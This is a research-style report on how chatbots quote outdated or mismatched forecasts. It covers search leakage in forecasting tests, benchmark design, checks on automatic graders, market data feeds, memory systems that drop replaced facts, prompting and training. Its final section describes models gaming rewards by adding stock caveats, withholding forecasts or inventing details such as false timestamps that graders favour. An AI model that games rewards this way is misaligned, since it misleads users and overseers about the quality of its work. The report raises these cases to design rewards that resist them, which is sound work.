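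| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with usable results | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

El Lahib and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that only 457 of the 38,879 pages from Google (1.2%) revealed the answer. The share of affected questions is much higher because each question had about 100 pages. A chatbot that opens only three or four pages would probably see the answer less often, but a tester couldn't rule it out.

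Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017, for instance, listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with a sidebar of recent headlines, or had the wrong date. One page was supposedly last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by not listing an event. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that included no war.

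To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer. Their model had a Brier score of 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major clues or the answer. They chose questions with severe leaks, so this difference is not the average effect of leakage. Leaks were also less common for more recent questions. Of the pages Google returned, 27% contained later information for questions opened in 2025, compared with 46% for questions opened in 2021.

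El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen collection of dated pages instead, although they didn't test this. For a test of stale forecasts, the collection should contain the news up to the user's date and nothing later.

### Other ways to get misleading results

The choice of questions can reveal the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. Such a question can resolve twelve years early only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early, and in another set at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. A tester can avoid this problem by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, or by not using outcomes to score the answers.

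A test for this failure should give full credit to a chatbot that finds and quotes a current market price for the right question, because relaying published forecasts is the behavior under study. In a test of forecasting ability, copying a published forecast would defeat the purpose.

Paleka and colleagues warn that if many questions depend on one event, such as a presidential election, a model that bets everything on one result can score highest by luck. One piece of news can also make dozens of forecasts outdated on the same day, so the questions should cover many separate events and several periods.

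Questions from prediction markets are not typical of what people ask chatbots. Of the 914 Polymarket questions that Paleka and colleagues list from ForecastBench, 468 are about sports. A match on a fixed date leaves few opportunities for a mismatched deadline, so a test full of such questions would make chatbots look too good. A better test would start from questions that users have asked and then look for the forecasts that a search returns.

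Average Brier scores, where lower is better, can mislead when questions differ in difficulty. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance of yes and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers the 5% questions perfectly but can only guess 50% on the others averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10. The tester should therefore compare chatbots only on the same items, and shouldn't treat a lower average as proof that a chatbot handles old forecasts well.

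The reference answers can also expire. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular sets of factual questions in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the answers that could change over time no longer matched what their search system found. One set still named China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would have been marked wrong. Across eight models, between 8% and 24% of the answers to these questions were correct but marked wrong.

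These numbers are probably somewhat too high, because the search system was right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked. The 64% comes from a set of yes-or-no questions, and it seems unlikely that so many of those answers had actually reversed. But the problem would be worse with forecasts, since prices can change by the hour. Each reference answer therefore needs a date, and the tester should save the source, the market's rules and its price at the same time, because pages may be hard to recover later. Ahmed and colleagues' automatic archiving worked for only 39 of 87 pages, even with official medical sources.

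Finally, the source must not contain a label that gives away the answer. Yadav (2026) reports in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that removing an "outdated" label from the old facts in one test lowered the accuracy of two comparison systems by 14 and 18 points. Some real pages carry a notice such as "this market has closed", so it would be reasonable to test those separately.

Less visible clues can matter too. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model released in 2021 on four-option questions that another model had generated from news articles. It chose the right option up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though it was given no documents and the events took place years after its release. A tester could run a similar check here by removing all dates and deadlines from the items and training a small model to separate the sound ones from the unsound.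 If it does much better than chance, the items contain an unintended clue.

### Live questions or archived markets?

A tester can ask chatbots about events that are still open, or replay old markets as if their outcomes were unknown. Hindcast, which Ye and colleagues built to test forecasting, shows how a replay can work.

Their archive contains about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each Polymarket question, they chose a cutoff date, usually the archive's last day, and the search tool returned only material written before that date. The archive stores posts as they were when captured, so it can't include later edits. Two separate checks enforce the cutoff in ordinary searches.

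Ye and colleagues started with 7,913 markets, of which 3,427 had settled as yes or no. A language model, given each outcome, searched the archive for posts supporting it, and the researchers kept only the markets with strong support. This selection favors search. They then balanced the outcomes, which left 216 markets, 106 yes and 110 no. In the original pool, 83% had settled as no.

With access to the archive, the best of the nine models, Qwen3-32B, improved its Brier score from 0.234 to 0.179, and its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 72.8%. Only a small reasoning model's score worsened, from 0.256 to 0.318. Even with the archive, three of the nine models did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

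Across eight of the models combined, search corrected 16 more sports answers than it spoiled, but spoiled 31 more entertainment answers than it corrected. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a certain song would top the US charts. Few songs do, but the models found enthusiastic fan posts and took them as evidence that the song would.

The paper also describes the market's price at the cutoff as a benchmark for the models, but its results tables don't include scores for the market.

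Replay would suit the four-version test because the tester can repeat it exactly with every new model and knows how each market's price moved. Besides Reddit posts, the archive would need news articles and market pages, where chatbots are likely to find forecasts. Each new model's training data will also cover more of the past, so the tester must keep adding recent markets.

Live testing avoids leakage because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Its usual disadvantage, as *FinForesight* (2026) notes, is the wait for results. That matters less here because only the Brier score depends on the outcome. A tester can check on the day the chatbot answers whether a forecast is stale or mismatched, by comparing it with the market's current price and rules.

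A tester could also build the four versions from a live market whose price has moved sharply in the past month. The tester would give the chatbot either today's price or a month-old article about the market, then ask about either the market's own deadline or a later one. The source would no longer be the same in every version, but the chatbot would be working with the real date.

Neither kind of controlled test measures how often users receive a bad forecast, because the tester chooses the source and a chatbot searching the web might find a better one. In an early round of *AusClinBench*, all ten models had live web search and answered 84–95% of the questions correctly, including questions for which the easiest answer to find online was superseded or foreign. To estimate how often the failure occurs in practice, the tester would have to ask ordinary chatbots ordinary questions and let them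 find the forecasts themselves.

### Checking the graders

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so a language model would probably do most of the grading. It should first copy out any flag in the answer and state what problem the flag describes, without knowing whether the forecast is sound. A grader that already knew the forecast was stale might read "as of 5 January" as a warning. The model, or simple software, can then compare the stated problem with the one recorded for the item.

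People should grade a sample of the answers to measure how often the automatic grader is wrong. At least two people should label each answer independently, without knowing which chatbot wrote it, and a third should settle disagreements. Ahmed and colleagues' annotators often disagreed at first, so the tester should define what counts as a flag, include borderline examples, and try out the definition before the main test.

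Agreement between two automatic graders doesn't show that their grades are correct, because both models can make the same mistake. This is possible even when agreement is almost perfect, as it was for Ahmed and colleagues' two graders on 840 medical answers (kappa 0.93). El Lahib and colleagues raise a related concern about their own study, in which one model both graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times.

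Once people have labeled a sample, the tester can correct the automatic grader's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real flags that the grader recognizes, and specificity is the share of answers without a flag that it correctly leaves unmarked. Suppose both are 90%, and the grader reported the 60% detection rate and 20% false alarm rate from the earlier example. The corrected detection rate is (0.6 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 62.5%, and the corrected false alarm rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 12.5%. The gap between them is 50 points instead of the measured 40, so the grader's mistakes made the chatbot look worse at telling sound forecasts from unsound ones than it is.

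The correction adds uncertainty. If the 90% figures came from 50 answers with a flag and 50 without, the standard error of the corrected gap would be about 8.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 33 to 67. The formula also assumes that the grader errs equally often on sound and unsound items, so the human sample should include enough of each to check this.

Testers should check the test items as well as the chatbot's answers. In an early round of *AusClinBench*, the labels for one question about rheumatic fever were swapped, so six correct answers were scored as another country's rule. With forecasts, the most likely mistake is to overlook a difference in the rules, as the annotator of the New York temperature contracts did. So when a chatbot flags an item that the tester considers sound, someone should reread both sets of rules before counting the flag as a false alarm.

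## What could make models flag the problem?

Developers could give a chatbot better data, remove superseded forecasts from what it reads, make it compare the user's question with the one the forecast addressed before it answers, or train it to flag mismatches. Researchers have tested versions of the last three, but with facts rather than forecasts.

### What a forecast feed should contain

A chatbot can't compare deadlines if it receives only a title and a price. A feed should supply the question, its rules, its deadline, the as-of time and the status (open, closed or resolved) along with the probability. Some indirect evidence suggests this would help, because the large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested used an explicit expiry date much more reliably than ordinary dates.

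Four forecasting sites let other software request most of this information. The table draws on Kalshi's *Get Market*, Polymarket's *List markets (keyset pagination)*, Manifold's documentation, and a guide to Metaculus's interface hosted on Mintlify, a software documentation platform.

| Site | Rules | Dates | Time of the last trade or forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Yes | Closing time and several expiry times | No | Yes |
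| Polymarket | Yes, but can be empty | End date, but can be empty | No | Yes |
| Manifold | Only in requests for a single market | Closing time | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus | Left out of lists by default | Scheduled closing and resolution times | Forecast history, in requests for a single post | Yes |

The dates in these feeds aren't always deadlines. Metaculus once asked how many people would die of COVID-19 before 2021. According to the sample data on Mintlify, forecasting was due to close on 1 November 2020 and the question to resolve in May 2022. The actual deadline, the end of 2020, is in the title. A chatbot that took either scheduled date as the deadline would find a false mismatch or miss a real one.

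Kalshi and Polymarket return the price of the last trade without its time. Developers can partly work around this by using the best current offers to buy and sell, which on Kalshi lag by at most a few seconds. They can also check the trading volume for the past 24 hours, since if it is zero, the last trade is at least a day old. Kalshi's "updated_time" field records the last change to the market's details, not the last trade, so a chatbot that presented it as the price's date could make an old price look new.

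Polymarket also returns the change in price over the past hour, day, week, month and year. This could be useful to a chatbot that has found a month-old article. If the price has moved by 35 points in a month, the number in the article is out of date.

Search results often omit the rules for resolving a question. Manifold's leave out the description, where a market's creator normally explains those rules. Metaculus's lists leave out the resolution criteria, the fine print and the forecast unless the software requests them. Even then, they include forecasts for only the top three questions in a group. A group can contain the same question with several deadlines, so the forecast for the user's deadline may be missing. On both sites, the software can fix this by requesting the full record of the chosen question before quoting its forecast.

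A market's status matters most when the event has already happened. In a sample response in Manifold's documentation, the market "Will I write a new blog post today?" has a probability of about 90%, but it has already resolved yes. If software passed only the probability to a chatbot, the chatbot would describe a settled event as 90% likely. Polymarket's *Market Details* advises developers to check a market's status before relying on its prices, because closed markets can still appear in searches.

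### Removing replaced forecasts

Ranking a chatbot's sources by date may put a new forecast ahead of the one it replaced, but the model can still read the old one. MemStrata, a memory system Yadav described in June 2026, instead removes replaced facts before they reach the model.

When a new statement arrives, MemStrata's software tries to divide it into a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 3600 seconds" has the setting as its subject and 3600 as its object. If the memory already contains 1800 for the same subject and relation, the software records that the old value is no longer valid and links it to the new one. It keeps the old entry, which could help answer questions about the past, though Yadav didn't test this.

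To answer a question, the software finds the valid entries closest to it in meaning and gives the model the original sentences. Retrieval doesn't need a language model and took about 2 seconds, compared with 16–18 seconds for systems that used one to re-rank or check the results.

A simpler system might check whether one statement replaces another by measuring how similar they are, but this doesn't work well. In Yadav's data, contradictory statements had an average similarity of 0.81, while paraphrases had 0.80. Forecasts would have the same problem, since "4% by 31 December" and "30% by 31 December" differ only in the number.

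MemStrata answered 95–100% of questions correctly in four tests on software facts that had changed, compared with 20–47% for ordinary retrieval. Much of the gap arose because the model with ordinary retrieval often declined to answer. In one test, it attempted only 6 of 20 questions. When Yadav required an answer to every question, ordinary retrieval was right 63–85% of the time and gave the old value 15–40% of the time. MemStrata was right 93–100% of the time and gave the old value at most 3% of the time.

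The old and new statements in these tests were identical except for the changed value, and neither had a label such as "outdated". The model with ordinary retrieval therefore had no way to determine which statement was newer, whereas MemStrata had a record of the order in which they arrived. A web search usually provides at least some dates.

Each prompt in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) contained four numbered statements and explained that a higher-numbered statement replaced a lower one about the same fact. When the prompt included the latest statement and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5 7B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version replaced one of the unrelated statements, the model answered only 33 correctly. Qwen3 14B, a somewhat larger and newer model, fell from 74 to 65. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the old value.

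So removing an old forecast may be safer than labeling it, at least with small models. However, the updates in this test were invented and often contradicted real facts. One replaced Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have preferred the old value partly because it was familiar. Familiarity may matter less with forecasts, because a model is less likely to remember last month's market price.

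Yadav's results are also limited because Yadav makes MemStrata, each test had only 20–30 items, and one 7-billion-parameter model answered all the questions. MemStrata handled about 97% of the simple test statements correctly, but only about 44% of messier text. Market feeds already have separate fields, so they should be easier to handle than news articles.

### A newer forecast for the same question

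MemStrata's rule would go wrong with forecasts if the subject were "the prime minister" and the relation were "chance of leaving office". If the software received a forecasting site's 30% chance that the prime minister would leave by the end of next year, and then a market's 4% chance of a departure by 31 December this year, it would remove the 30%, even though both forecasts may be accurate.

A newer forecast replaces an older one only if it covers the same event with the same definition, deadline and resolution source. The easiest way to ensure this is to match forecasts by the exchange's identifier for the market. A new price for the same market would then replace the old one, while prices for other markets would remain. If the exchange changed the market's rules, the software should start a new entry.

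This would not detect when two exchanges list the same question, but keeping both prices does little harm if each has its date and rules. Merging two different questions is worse, because the model would lose the forecast that fits.

### When news arrives without a new forecast

News can make a forecast outdated before anyone publishes a new one. If a prime minister's coalition breaks up this morning, an article about it may not mention last week's forecast, so the chatbot would have to infer that the forecast is outdated.

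*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference with personal facts. In one example, a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions having broken a leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, with three questions each. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes that it does, and one makes a practical request that depends on it.

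Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the existing models, 55%. When the new information was about the same thing as the old fact, such as a move to another city, the model correctly answered 92% of direct questions but only 30% of questions that assumed the old fact was still true. When the new information affected the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg, those scores were 69% and 14%.

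Users could easily make the same kind of assumption about a forecast, for example by asking "Since there's only a 4% chance that the prime minister leaves, should I sign this contract?" The results suggest that a chatbot might accept the 4% even if it would have recognized the figure as outdated when asked about it directly.

Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that checks old entries whenever new information arrives. A language model decides whether to keep each related entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it scored only 32% and 43% on the two sets of practical requests, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without the prototype (71% and 55%). The same researchers designed both the prototype and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

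The "unknown" label would suit forecasts well. After the coalition breaks up, the system could mark last week's 4% as unreliable without guessing the new probability. The chatbot could then search for a newer price, or quote the 4% with a warning that it predates the news. This would work best in products that store forecasts and monitor the news. An ordinary chatbot that starts each search from scratch would have to look for relevant news before answering.

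### Writing out both questions before quoting

Developers could also instruct the model to list the user's event, definition and deadline, then the same details for the forecast, then today's date and the as-of date. In the prime minister example, it would write "by 5 December next year" beside "by 31 December this year", making the mismatch easy to notice. Ordinary software could also compare the dates. The model should copy the user's wording instead of rephrasing it, because a mistaken rephrasing turned the academic program MATS into a trucking show.

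Nobody seems to have tested this exact step. The closest evidence comes from Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*. They collected 458 questions with real Google results and had experts classify how the results for each question differed. For some questions, the results didn't conflict. For others, some results were outdated or false. Other questions had complementary answers, which can all be right because they concern different things. For example, the biggest airport by area is not the biggest by number of passengers. The remaining questions had results with conflicting opinions or research findings.

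The researchers then compared an ordinary prompt with two that made the model identify the type of difference. The two-step version had it name the type in one request and answer in another, while the one-step version combined both in a single request. A language model judged whether each answer handled the difference appropriately, for example by giving the latest figure when older results were outdated.

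On average, the two-step version raised the share of appropriate answers by 9 percentage points. The paper reports an average gain of 5.5 points for the one-step version, but the scores in its results table imply about 7. The gains varied widely between types. The table shows the percentage of appropriate answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on.

| Search results | Ordinary prompt | Two steps | One step | Given the correct type |
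|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 90.1 |
| Complementary answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 78.1 | 94.7 |
| Some outdated or false | 74.2 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 87.9 |

Nearly all the improvement came on questions with conflicting opinions. On questions with outdated or false results, the two-step version gained about one question and the one-step version about three. Neither version helped with complementary answers, the category that forecasts with different deadlines most resemble. Both versions did worse when there was no conflict, so a chatbot that has to look for problems may raise more false alarms.

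Even the best model named the right type of conflict only 65% of the time, but comparing two deadlines is much easier, provided that the model has found them. Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave models instructions for handling near-miss pages, but these had little benefit either, so developers shouldn't expect too much from a prompt alone. A prompt would probably help more with deadlines than with subtle differences in definitions.

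The comparison needs to cover the full rules, not just a search snippet. Cattan and colleagues found that snippets often left out the context needed to resolve a conflict. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave different years. The full articles showed the years referred to different events, such as the first car and the founding of different divisions.

An extra step also makes the chatbot slower, but developers can limit the delay by running the step only when the chatbot is about to quote a probability. The user doesn't need to see the comparison, so the answer may be only a sentence longer.

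### Training on conflicting evidence

Training could make models do this comparison by default, so that it doesn't depend on a developer's prompt. Existing methods mostly teach models when to rely on a retrieved document, not when to warn the user about it.

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one component to measure whether texts are about the same thing and another to measure whether their facts agree. A third signal estimates whether the language model can answer the question from memory. The system passes all three signals to the language model as additional input. With Llama 3 8B, the system detected factual conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for a prompt-based method. The rate at which misleading documents overrode the model's correct knowledge also fell by 29.3 percentage points.

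Separating the topic from the facts is promising for forecasts, because a mismatched forecast usually has the right topic. But the researchers trained the system to recognize contradictions, and a 4% chance by this December doesn't contradict a 30% chance by next December. The system would need new training examples that pair true statements answering different questions. Its third signal would also be less useful, since a model's memory can't contain the outcome of a future event.

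Another method, *KnowPO* (2024), uses pairs of better and worse answers to train a model to follow useful evidence and ignore irrelevant text. It balances the lengths of the answers and the mix of examples, because this kind of training can otherwise produce unintended preferences. If the better answer in every pair contained a flag, a model could learn to flag every answer, or to prefer long answers, since flags add length.

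Suppose a user asks on 5 December whether the prime minister will leave office by 31 December, and a market gives a 4% chance as of 9 a.m. that day. Trainers could create the following examples by changing one detail at a time.

| Change | What the better answer should contain |
|---|---|
| None | The 4%, its deadline and its time, without a warning |
| The user asks about the next twelve months | A flag that the 4% covers only 26 days |
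| The price is from 20 October | A flag that the price is more than six weeks old and may have changed |
| The market also counts an announced resignation | A flag that the prime minister could announce a resignation but stay in office past 31 December |
| The market has resolved yes | A statement that the prime minister has already left office |

In the first example, the worse answer would contain a needless warning. In the others, it would quote the 4% without mentioning the problem. Trainers should also include harmless changes, such as a price from ten minutes earlier or rules reworded without changing their meaning. Otherwise, the model could learn to flag any difference.

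### Rewards that are hard to exploit

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because training and testing reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, so a model should always guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model should say "I don't know". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), many of the most widely cited benchmarks give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

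Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests. The same argument applies to forecasts. If graders give credit for any answer with a number and a working link, a model gains little by reporting that it found no suitable forecast.

To make models flag the problem, the reward has to depend on whether the forecast fits the question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) is about training models to reason about their uncertainty, which is not enough here. A chatbot can be rightly certain that a market's forecast is 4% and still not notice that the user asked about a different period.

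A simple reward could use the penalties from the earlier flagging example, 4 for a missed problem and 1 for a needless warning. Suppose half the training forecasts are sound and half have exactly one of four possible problems. The table shows the average penalty for several strategies, first when any warning counts and then when a warning must name the actual problem. In the second case, a general caveat counts as a missed problem on an unsound forecast and as a needless warning on a sound one. Each wrong specific warning adds a penalty of 1.

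| Strategy | Any warning counts | Must name the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always add the same general caveat | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Always list all four possible problems | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Correctly flag 60% of problems, and needlessly flag 20% of sound forecasts | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If any warning earns credit, a chatbot that adds a stock caveat to every answer scores higher than one that can partly tell good forecasts from bad ones, so training on that score would encourage constant warnings. Requiring the chatbot to name the problem reverses the ranking. A chatbot should not be penalized for giving the deadline and the as-of date without calling them a problem.

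A chatbot could still avoid every penalty by claiming that it found no suitable forecast. Trainers could prevent this by also penalizing it for withholding a sound forecast. If that penalty were 2, a chatbot that always withheld the forecast would have an average penalty of 1.0, slightly worse than the 0.9 for the chatbot that catches 60% of the problems.

A model might also learn to invent details that graders like, such as "as of 9 a.m. today", so software should compare every date in the answer with the stored source. If the source doesn't give a time for the price, the answer should say that the time is unknown. Some training examples should contain misleading dates, such as a page updated today that quotes a price from October. Otherwise, the model may learn to use whichever date is most prominent.

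Trainers would need to test the model on events, exchanges and wording that it hadn't seen in training. They should also leave one kind of mismatch out of the training data, such as a different resolution source, and check whether the model still notices it. A model that has only learned to look for two different deadlines would fail that test.
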